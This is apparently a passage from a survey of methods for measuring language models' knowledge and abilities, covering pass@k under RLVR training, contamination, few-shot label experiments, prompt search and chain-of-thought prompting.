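A small drop in pass@k at large k can easily be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and treats this as a sign of sharpening. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is equivalent to one problem.

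Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, set a stricter standard, under which the trained model must be clearly ahead at some number of tries and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models at once. The length limits distort the comparison because an answer cut off partway counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%.

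On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, but two with 7 billion did not. Chen Yang also trained four models from one small base model, and all four fell behind it at around 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096. Such small losses are easier to detect with more problems than with more samples per problem. In simulations that used about a million answers, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each revealed a loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each.

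Training makes some problems much easier for a model and others much harder, which the average hides. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved the first in 105 tries and the second in none. Chen Yang traces the whole loss at large k to the 2% to 3% of problems that the model stops solving after training, usually because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that a model is most likely to stop solving the problems it rarely solved before training. In Chen Yang's figures, though, hard problems get easier on average.

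Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training makes new problems solvable but that larger losses conceal the gain. They followed 265 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 tries. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once. But a single success after 256 failures is weak evidence of learning. If the success rate hadn't changed, a single success across the two sets of tries would be equally likely to fall in either set. The model solved only 27 of the 70 problems more than once, and only 3 at least five times. The losses have somewhat better support. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it had originally solved, including 32 that it had answered correctly at least five times before training.

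In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) looked for new abilities in 20 released models, each trained from a model that already wrote out long reasoning before its answer. A problem counted as newly solved if the starting model had finished all eight tries and got each one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Shan Yang drew more samples or read the solutions. Eight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%, which helps explain why so few held up.

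The same weakness affects some of the evidence on the other side. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent's best result in two attempts beat the untrained model's best in sixteen. In *PRISM* (2026), coding problems with no success in 16 tries became steadily more solvable during training. However, sixteen failures are consistent with a success rate of 17%, and the model in *PRISM* was trained on those same problems.

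*AuXSpec* (2026) gives better evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Its task is to write precise conditions that a program's output must meet. With 256 tries per problem, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. But the gap was still shrinking as the number of tries grew, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also reports a gain, from a different training objective, but of only three problems.

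Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RLVR raised the success rate from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which is fair for the 94.5% it could solve before RLVR. By the measure that Yue and colleagues use, the 2.4-point gain at 256 tries is a small increase in what the model can solve.

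| Trained model | Change with one try (points) | Change with many tries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Yue and colleagues) | +18.1 | −5.2 (256 tries) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH-500 (Chen and colleagues) | +13.0 | −3.2 (256 tries) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B (Chen Yang) | +7.6 | −2.0 (128 tries) |
| AceReason-7B (Chen Yang) | +5.3 | +0.8 (128 tries) |
| Bangera and Gupta's model | +3.3 | +2.4 (256 tries) |

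In mathematics, Yue and colleagues seem right about the main effect of the training, since most of the gain with one try comes from problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. Their stronger claim, that the training adds nothing new, doesn't fit *AuXSpec* well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the result depends on how close the starting model is to doing the task. The number of tries can also change where the knowledge boundary appears to be. Judged on one answer per problem, Qwen2.5-7B would appear to have gained a large new ability from the training, but 256 answers per problem would show that it had lost some ability.

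### Telling whether a task is new to a model

All of these tests need a way to check the answers. In *Active Instruction Tuning*, Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to detect, without correct answers, that a whole task is unfamiliar to a model. They reasoned that a model that recognises a task should still recognise it when a few words of the instructions are missing.

Their method takes the model's own answer to an input and records its probability. It then deletes about one word in five from the instructions, at random, and measures how far the probability of that same answer moves. The average movement is the task's *prompt uncertainty*:

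U = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ |pᵢ₀ − pᵢⱼ|.

Here pᵢ₀ is the probability of the answer to input i under the full instructions, and pᵢⱼ is its probability under damaged version j of those instructions. Kung and colleagues used 10 inputs and 20 damaged versions per task. If an answer had a probability of 0.6 under the full instructions, and 0.5 and 0.3 under two damaged versions, the average movement would be 0.2.

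To test whether this reflects novelty, they took eight word-analogy tasks that their model had never trained on. They trained it on four and measured its prompt uncertainty before and after on the other four and on 620 unrelated tasks. Prompt uncertainty fell by 0.039 on the four held-out analogy tasks and by 0.0018 on the unrelated ones. The probability the model assigned to its answers on the held-out analogy tasks did not rise, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the change.

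The experiment covers only one kind of task and four test cases, on a model that was small even in 2023. Low prompt uncertainty also doesn't show that a model can do a task, since a model that misread the task in the same way every time would have low prompt uncertainty too. Kung and colleagues describe a group of "difficult" tasks on which the model's answers were stable but had low probability, and training on those tasks did not improve its performance on new ones.

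### Test items seen in training

A model may have seen the test items and their answers during training, which researchers call contamination. The model that scored 34 out of 100 could have memorised 12 leaked answers and guessed the rest, and no cut-off would distinguish this from really knowing 12% of the task. The difference matters a great deal when the task tests a skill, but very little when it tests facts, which a model has to remember anyway.

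One way to check whether a model has seen a multiple-choice question before is to hide an answer option and ask the model to supply it. A model that can do so has probably seen the question, although it can sometimes infer the missing option from the others. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option far more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones about machine learning and finance.

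Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, attached a contamination warning to every item in a test of knowledge boundaries. The test consists mostly of short factual questions, so its results concern facts more than skills. Its 1,200 items fall into four zones:

- Zone A has 420 real questions on relatively well-known matters.
- Zone B has 300 real questions on less well-known ones.
- Zone C has 240 real questions with an added difficulty, such as a suggested wrong answer.
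- Zone D has 240 invented questions with no supported answer, such as who received the "Valewick Medal" for a certain radio series in 2019.

A model earns a point for a right answer in the first three zones and for saying it doesn't know in Zone D. Refusing on policy grounds earns nothing. Meng and colleagues kept 1,080 items for the final test and ran nine open models on them with greedy decoding. The table shows five of the models.

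| Model | Overall score | Right answers, A to C | "Don't know", D | "Don't know", A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 48% | 92% | 6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 54% | 44% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 34% | 100% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 41% | 11% | 0.1% |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 24% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The chance level on this test is 20%, because a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would be right on the 213 of 1,080 items in Zone D. Three of the nine models scored lower. Qwen3-8B's perfect record in Zone D is less impressive because it also said "don't know" to more than a third of the questions that have answers.

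The figures for Zone D may not reflect knowledge. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of the development questions, and it separated Zone D questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98. A language model could use the same clues and abstain because a question looks invented. The figures also depend on the instructions. With a shorter prompt, Llama-3-8B's rate of "don't know" answers in Zone D rose from 11% to 73%, while its rate of correct answers in the other zones fell from 41% to 37%.

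The contamination risk ratings were of little use. Meng and colleagues rated each real question as low, medium or high risk from its wording, how well known its subject is and how predictable its answer is, without access to the models' training data. If memorised answers were raising scores, the models should have done better on high-risk questions than on comparable low-risk ones. But matching the two groups by zone, subject and question type left only ten questions in each. Qwen3.5-9B got one more question right in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group, and Mistral-Small got one fewer.

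Looser matching gave larger groups, but the results were no more consistent. Qwen3.5-9B scored 9 points higher on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones when Meng and colleagues matched by subject alone, and 10 points lower when they matched by zone alone. Without any matching, FLAN-T5-XL answered 45% of the low-risk questions correctly and 2% of the high-risk ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The groups evidently contain different kinds of question. Meng and colleagues accept that these comparisons don't measure memorisation, and they recommend pairing each public test with a hidden one that is regularly refreshed from recent sources.

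## What the examples in a prompt tell a model

A model may learn a task from the exemplars in a few-shot prompt as well as from its training data. If it learns the task from the exemplars, passing a few-shot probe doesn't show that it could do the task beforehand. But the exemplars may just make clear which task the tester has in mind. In that case, a pass reveals an ability the model already had, while a failure may only mean that it didn't recognise the task.

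For a factual question, exemplars can only show a model what kind of answer to give. A model can't learn from four other capitals that the capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda. But exemplars of a whole task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, may contain the entire rule. Most of the experiments below use classification tasks like this, in which each exemplar's answer, called its label, comes from a short fixed list.

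### Exemplars with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models use these labels by replacing each one with a random choice from the list, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". They gave six models 16 exemplars at a time and tested them on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, except for GPT-3, the largest model, which took only six of the sets. Random labels lowered most scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models still scored clearly higher with randomly labelled exemplars than with none.

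If exemplars still help when their labels are wrong, something else in them must be helping. Min and colleagues changed or removed the other parts one at a time. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to choose the most probable label. Giving the model only the inputs or only the labels worked about as badly as giving it no exemplars.

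But as long as the prompt kept its paired layout, models kept most of the gain with either the right kind of input or the right list of labels. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 95% of its gain in classification when the exemplars were unrelated sentences with randomly assigned labels from the right list. In the other cases where Min and colleagues give a figure, models kept 75% to 87%.

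Some effects were larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial news sentences. On many classification sets, several models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with newer models and measured both accuracy and the probability each model assigned to the right label. Random labels made the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, do worse by the probability measure on all nine datasets. On film reviews, the logarithm of the probability fell by 0.51 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.6. A right label whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.54 would still be the most probable, so accuracy alone can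 miss the change. Kossen and colleagues found that the harm grew with the number of exemplars and the size of the model. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 exemplars and models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Two separate abilities could explain these results. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them *task recognition* and *task learning*. In task recognition, the model works out from the exemplars which familiar task it faces, and then applies what it already knows. It doesn't matter which label goes with which input, so the probability of an answer y to a new input x obeys

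P(y | x, exemplar pairs) = P(y | x, exemplar inputs, exemplar labels).

In task learning, the model learns a new rule from the example pairs, so incorrect pairs should prevent this. Pan and colleagues used three kinds of label to separate the two abilities.

| Condition | Label on a positive review | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "positive" | recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", at random | recognition |
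| Abstract | an arbitrary symbol, the same for every positive review in the prompt | learning |

They reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to be biased towards "negative". They also stripped the abstract prompts of any wording that described the task. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) on 16 classification datasets.

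With eight exemplars and random labels, which test recognition, the smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above guessing, and neither larger models nor more exemplars raised random-label scores much. Learning, tested with abstract labels, depended heavily on both model size and the number of exemplars. Small models did poorly however many exemplars they got, but the largest models improved steadily with more exemplars and, with 32, scored well above their results with random labels. At 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. Scores rose more slowly on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

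The term "task learning" overstates what the model does in some of these cases. A model that sees 32 examples, with good reviews labeled "@" and bad ones "#", may already distinguish praise from complaint and only need to learn which symbol goes with which. Pan and colleagues concede that the ability could be an advanced form of recognition.

A model can also predict labels well without being able to state the rule behind them. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) made up 48 rules for labelling items whose attributes were low, medium or high. One such rule required at least two of three attributes to have certain values. They gave four instruction-trained models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out every other rule of the same form. The models often labelled new items correctly but stated the wrong rule, typically by including attributes that made no difference.

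Some evidence suggests that the two abilities use different parts of a model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads mainly pushed the output towards the list of possible labels, while others helped to choose the right label from it. Yang and colleagues attribute weak zero-shot scores to poor recognition of that list, so a model can fail a zero-shot test of a task it can do. The abilities also don't necessarily improve together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied Pan and colleagues' conditions to models saved at different stages of training, and often found that one ability rose while the other fell.

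### Flipped labels

Random labels contradict one another, so even a model that attends closely to them has no alternative rule to follow. Flipped labels are a harder test because they form a consistent rule, with every positive review labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should have scored well below 50% on their two-label tasks.

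With flipped labels in the prompt's examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have taken it to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%. The largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about the level of guessing, and smaller models changed little. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better.

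Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than the original models did, but they never scored below chance, even with every label flipped.

Min and colleagues' experiment shows that exemplars can help without teaching the task. It doesn't rule out that models can learn from labels, because the largest model tested was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues found couldn't follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues, however, overstate their own result when they conclude that large models can override what they learned in training. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, models learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but they remained less certain than with correct labels, and adding exemplars eventually stopped narrowing the gap.

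The influence of a prompt's labels grows gradually with model size, starting in small models, so there is no fixed size at which labels begin to matter. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight exemplars per prompt. Its accuracy on one set of film reviews was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so this 8-billion-parameter model followed the exemplars about half the time. *Semantic Anchors* concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, partly because its "semantic override rate" is zero. But that rate can only be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the change more directly in models with roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The meaning of the label words had 1.03 times as much influence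 as the exemplars in the smallest model and 0.73 times as much in the largest.

One of Krishna Kumar's tasks is a good example of recognition. Llama had to say whether two questions meant the same thing, and it scored 40.6% with no exemplars and 78.4% with correct ones. With every label flipped, it still scored 71.6% against the true answers. The exemplars can't have taught it the right rule, since they showed the opposite one. (Part of the gain could come from a change in which answer the model favours when unsure.)

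In a test of facts, wrong exemplars could also make a model seem not to know something it knows. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that current models such as GPT-5.6 Sol often follow misleading exemplars that contradict real-world facts, and that larger base models resist them no better than smaller ones.

### Prompting as a choice among known tasks

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, offer a theory in which exemplars do nothing except identify a task. They treat the training text as a mixture of many tasks, none of them marked as such. Given a prompt, the model in effect weighs each task by how common it was in training and how well it explains the exemplars:

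P(task | exemplars) ∝ P(task) × P(exemplars | task).

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. Both pairs fit two rules, "name the capital" and "name the largest city". If the first rule was nine times as common in training, the odds are still nine to one after both pairs, and the model will probably answer Washington.

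Now suppose the examples are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, and that each has a probability of 0.98 under the largest-city rule and 0.02, as a mistake, under the capital rule. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "largest city" by 49. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to about 5 to 1 after Sydney, and reach about 267 to 1 after Istanbul, so the model should answer New York.

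Wies and colleagues prove that a modest number of exemplars is enough under certain conditions, mainly that every task made up at least some minimum share of the training text and that the tasks are distinguishable. The theory also explains why random labels have little effect. Film reviews paired with "positive" and "negative" suggest a sentiment task, and no other familiar task fits the examples better when the labels are shuffled.

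The choice of exemplars can determine whether a model appears to have an ability. Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. The models scored 16% and 20% with eight exemplars that could fit several rules, and 56% and 60% with eight that pointed to distinctive national sports. The individual answers are facts, but the score for the whole task depended on the exemplars, and a few-shot probe with the vaguer set would have badly underestimated both models.

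Consistent notation helps too. In another test, each exemplar used a multiplication sign but gave the sum as the answer. As the number of exemplars rose towards 50, the larger Qwen3 model settled on addition. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, its probabilities for the correct digits stayed erratic.

### Tasks outside the training set

If a task never appeared in training, its P(task) is zero, and no number of exemplars can raise it. Taken strictly, the theory implies that a model can't pass a few-shot probe on a new task. Kossen and colleagues tried to create a task that was certainly new by asking models which of two of the researchers had written a private message. Nearly every model did better than chance once it had seen enough messages. The models can't have known these two people's writing styles, but their training data probably included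 other text about who wrote what. Whether the task was new depends on whether "tell two writers apart" counts as one task or as a separate task for each pair of writers.

Small models trained from scratch avoid this ambiguity, because the researcher knows every task they have seen. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined a task as a direction w in ten-dimensional space, where the right answer to an input x is w·x. They trained each model only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on all directions with 50 items per prompt. Models trained within narrower angles did well only on directions like those they had seen. Models trained within an angle of about 120 degrees or more did well on every direction, including those pointing the opposite way, which they could not have done by only choosing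 among their training tasks.

The result is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because few tasks were missing from training. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120 degrees of a fixed one. But the furthest missing task was 60 degrees from any task in training.

It is odd that a model can do new tasks at all, since training rewards it for treating every prompt as one of its training tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that success on new tasks is a stage before the model memorises its training tasks. In their version of the problem, the learner first acquires a simple rule that also works for new tasks. With more data, it memorises the training tasks and gets worse at new ones. Neither experiment used language models, so they show only that in-context learning need not consist entirely of selecting among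 training tasks.

Other theoretical work replaces the strict limit with a gradual one. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the extra error on new tasks grows at most in proportion to their distance from the training tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that including more extreme tasks in training makes a model better at selecting the right task when conditions change, but makes its predictions worse when data are scarce.

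A model can also do an unfamiliar task by combining familiar ones. Tong and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.2-3B a fixed plan for adding seven-digit numbers in steps it had practised, such as six-digit and one-digit addition. Its predictions were less steady under a second plan, which included seven-digit additions as steps and did worse than asking for the answer directly. A model that fails a task in one go may therefore still be able to do it with a plan, but only if it can do the individual steps.

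### A control with four conditions

A researcher can test what the exemplars contribute by running the same items four ways: zero-shot, with correct labels, with random labels, and with arbitrary symbols as labels. The three versions with exemplars should use the same exemplar inputs. Each symbol prompt needs a fresh assignment of symbols and shouldn't describe the task. Shuffling the exemplars also helps, because Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to those nearest the question.

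The scores in this table are invented. Each task has two equally common labels, so the chance level is 50%. With 400 test items per condition, differences of less than about 7 points could be noise.

| Invented task | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Random labels | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review praise or complaint? | 88% | 91% | 89% | 70% |
| Is this repair request urgent or routine? | 53% | 84% | 80% | 58% |
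| Which of two colleagues wrote this message? | 50% | 79% | 51% | 77% |

The model could already sort reviews, and the examples added almost nothing. Its lower score with symbols means only that it is worse at learning a new set of labels.

When the model sorted repair requests into urgent and routine, exemplars with correct labels raised its score by 31 points over zero-shot, and exemplars with random labels raised it by 27. Random labels can't teach the rule, so the model could already tell the two kinds of request apart and needed the exemplars to recognise what the tester wanted. A zero-shot test alone would wrongly suggest that the model can't do the task.

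On the colleagues' messages, the gain disappeared when the labels were random and remained when they were symbols. The model must have learned the difference between the two writers from the examples. Passing this few-shot probe shows that the model can learn the task from a prompt, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't show that the model could do the task before seeing the examples.

If all four scores were near 50%, the model might lack the ability, or the exemplars might fit too many rules. The researcher could then try exemplars for which the likely rules give different answers, such as Sydney and Istanbul, which are the largest cities in their countries but not the capitals.

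The random-label condition is harder to interpret with large models. Kossen et al. suggest that a capable model might notice the answers are random and imitate them. It would then score near 50% even on a task it knew well, so the results for the repair requests could look like those for the messages. A fifth run with flipped labels, marked against the flipped rule, can help distinguish the two tasks. A model that already favours the right labels should do better with correct labels than with flipped ones, while swapping the names of two unknown colleagues should make no difference to its score.

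*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used this comparison to test whether models can tell which of two disturbances researchers had applied to their activations. With no exemplars, some Qwen models did better than guessing, and they also did better with exemplars that used the correct names than with ones that swapped them. Gemma 4 31B showed a similar but much weaker gap, possibly because it favored the correct names too slightly for a zero-shot test to detect.

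A high score with symbols may not require a language model, because a simple program can copy the label of an exemplar that closely resembles the test item. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore compares its language model with a program that predicts from the labels of the most similar exemplars. If such a program also scored 77% on the colleagues' messages, the language model's score would be weak evidence that it had learned anything about how either colleague writes.

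## Where better prompting helps and where it does not

A better prompt sometimes gets the right answer from a model that has failed a test. How much it helps depends on the kind of task. Rewording a factual question can double the number of facts that a small model gets right. In school mathematics, adding worked examples to the prompt now does little for most recent models and makes some of them worse.

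### Facts: searching for a wording that works

Yin and colleagues' search method starts from unfinished sentences, such as "The host country of Australian Capital Territory is", and adjusts each one step by step to make the right answer more probable.

Because the program works towards a known answer, it could end up with a prompt that forces the model to produce it. To prevent this, the search minimises a total with three parts:

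Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁R(X, Q) + λ₂δ(X).

Here X is the adjusted prompt, Q the original one and A the right answer. L is low when the model is likely to produce A somewhere in its output. R grows as the model's internal representation of the prompt moves away from that of the original, so it penalises changes of meaning. δ keeps the prompt close to real tokens, which is necessary because the search adjusts the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model, and most such lists don't match any token. When a list comes close enough to that of a real token, the program replaces it with that token. λ₁ and λ₂ control how much R and δ count.

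The next table gives the share of facts that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 got right on two collections, PARAREL and KAssess.

| Way of asking | PARAREL | KAssess |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, no exemplars | 34% | 24% |
| Any available wording, no exemplars | 55% | 50% |
| One wording, with exemplars | 58% | 32% |
| Any available wording, with exemplars | 67% | 51% |
| Searched wording | 71% | 70% |

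The search doubled the number of facts that counted as known on PARAREL and almost tripled it on KAssess, compared with one fixed wording. Exemplars and ordinary paraphrases together reached 67% on PARAREL, so most of the gain there didn't need a search. The search mattered much more for GPT-2, an older and smaller model. It raised GPT-2's score on PARAREL from 9% to 48%, while exemplars and paraphrases reached only 20%.

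The penalties seem to stop the search from forcing answers. When Yin and colleagues gave the search false facts as targets, it succeeded with LLaMA2 on 3.4% of them, about as often as ordinary paraphrases did (3.3%). AutoPrompt, an earlier search method that doesn't penalise changes of meaning, succeeded on 88%.

But a prompt can also give away part of an answer, and testing with false facts is a poor way to detect this. One search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". The answer is indigo, and the new wording reveals that it is a dye. Three students compared a sample of searched prompts with the originals and judged that 83% of the prompts for LLaMA2 kept their meaning. If 17% of the successful prompts also changed the meaning, the share of PARAREL facts known under a fair wording could be as low as 59%.

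Models cannot recall some facts however the prompt is worded. Even with the search, five models scored only around 20% on exam questions from 30 subjects, which suggests that they had never learned most of the answers.

### How much thinking adds

The best-known prompting technique is chain-of-thought, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt either shows worked solutions or adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggested that this helps most when the model is large and the task is hard and takes several steps.

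Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to see where chain-of-thought prompting had worked. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

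The biggest exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. Sprague and colleagues point out that most of these tasks need arithmetic, logic or step-by-step procedures anyway. The large gains from chain-of-thought prompting on these tasks in 2022 are also less impressive than they looked. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that exemplars with invalid reasoning helped as much as valid ones, so the models can't have been learning sound reasoning from the exemplars. Some of the tasks also have shortcuts, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025). In one task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three commands of a certain type always mean "triangle".

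Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets, without exemplars. The table shows the average scores.

| Benchmark family | Direct answer | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic tasks | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Informal reasoning, such as reading comprehension | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

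Even the gain on knowledge comes largely from mathematics. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of it came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. (These are multiple-choice tests, so they are little evidence about whether thinking helps a model recall a fact from memory.)

To find out why thinking helps, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write the plan for a school word problem as a short computer program. When a model had to state the answer straight after writing the plan, it often got little of the benefit of thinking. It did much better if it worked through the plan in steps, and usually better still if a computer ran the program. The models could often set up a problem correctly but couldn't do the arithmetic without writing it down.

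Thinking did not help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions in the mathematics group. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% with or without it, close to the chance level of 25%. The models appear to lack the ability to answer these questions, but there may also have been something wrong with the test, since it is odd that models as different as Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o did equally badly.

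### Worked exemplars in mathematics

Recent models write out their working on mathematics problems after a short instruction, and often without one. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked exemplars still help. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and box its final answer, and some also included exemplars. The test problems were 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH.

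The researchers first had to correct the scoring. Common testing software took the last number in a response as the answer, so it extracted 12 from one response in which the model had boxed the right answer, 6. This scoring made exemplars appear to help, because they showed models how to end a response.

Once Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer, eight exemplars generally did no better than none for the Qwen2.5 models, and often did worse. Results varied little across seven methods of choosing the exemplars. Exemplars with longer solutions written by stronger models did better than ordinary ones, and in a few cases beat the zero-shot score. Exemplars also clearly helped some weak or old models, including LLaMA2-7B. These models probably had little training on worked solutions, so the exemplars showed them steps they couldn't easily produce alone.

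Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models ignore the exemplars. Replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX" usually made no significant difference. They also examined Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which control how much each new token draws on each earlier one. While the model wrote its answer, the weights were low on the exemplars and much higher on the instructions and the test question. The main illustration shows one attention head on one problem, but averages over all heads in each layer look similar.

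The errors on GSM8K suggest that "ignore" is too strong, because the exemplars changed which problems the models got wrong even though they didn't raise the score. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong with no exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both groups. The exemplars therefore helped on 92 problems and hurt on 91. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models.

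Worked exemplars from the GSM8K dataset lowered the score of Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model scored 83.8% on GSM8K when given only the problems, but never above 74.2% with these exemplars. It scored 82% to 84% with exemplars it had generated itself, so most of the drop seems to come from having to copy an unfamiliar style.

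Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training in mathematics, needed more guidance. It scored 67.3% when given only the problem, 81.4% with "Let's think step by step" and up to 80.3% with exemplars from the dataset. In one published response, Llama gave a wrong answer immediately, worked out the right one and then went back to the wrong one. The "step by step" instruction probably helped by making it calculate before answering.

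Scoring can matter far more than any of this. Pushkin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one exemplar. It scored 3.0% when they looked for the answer after four hash marks, as in the dataset, and 86.9% when they asked the model to restate its final answer. A researcher who used only the first method would conclude that the model can hardly do school mathematics.

### Sorting text and judging against a rubric

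In classification tasks, examples can show which labels to use and where to draw the line between them. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four. GPT-5.2's scores typically rose by 1% to 3%, as on film reviews, where they went from 95.3 to 96.2. It gained slightly more on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where people may draw the line differently. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though it lost about 4% on one set of questions.

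Training to follow instructions seems to provide some of the same help. On tasks with images and text, *FewMMBench* (2026) found only marginal gains for models with such training, but gains of more than ten points for some base models without it.

Other 2026 tests found large losses:

- In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 out of 1 on a classification test with no exemplars, 0.64 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. With exemplars, it wrote longer answers in which the label was harder to pick out.
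- In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), exemplars lowered the score in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. Qwen 3 235B lost 26 points at classifying the outcomes of court cases, possibly because exemplars of rare outcomes made it expect them too often.
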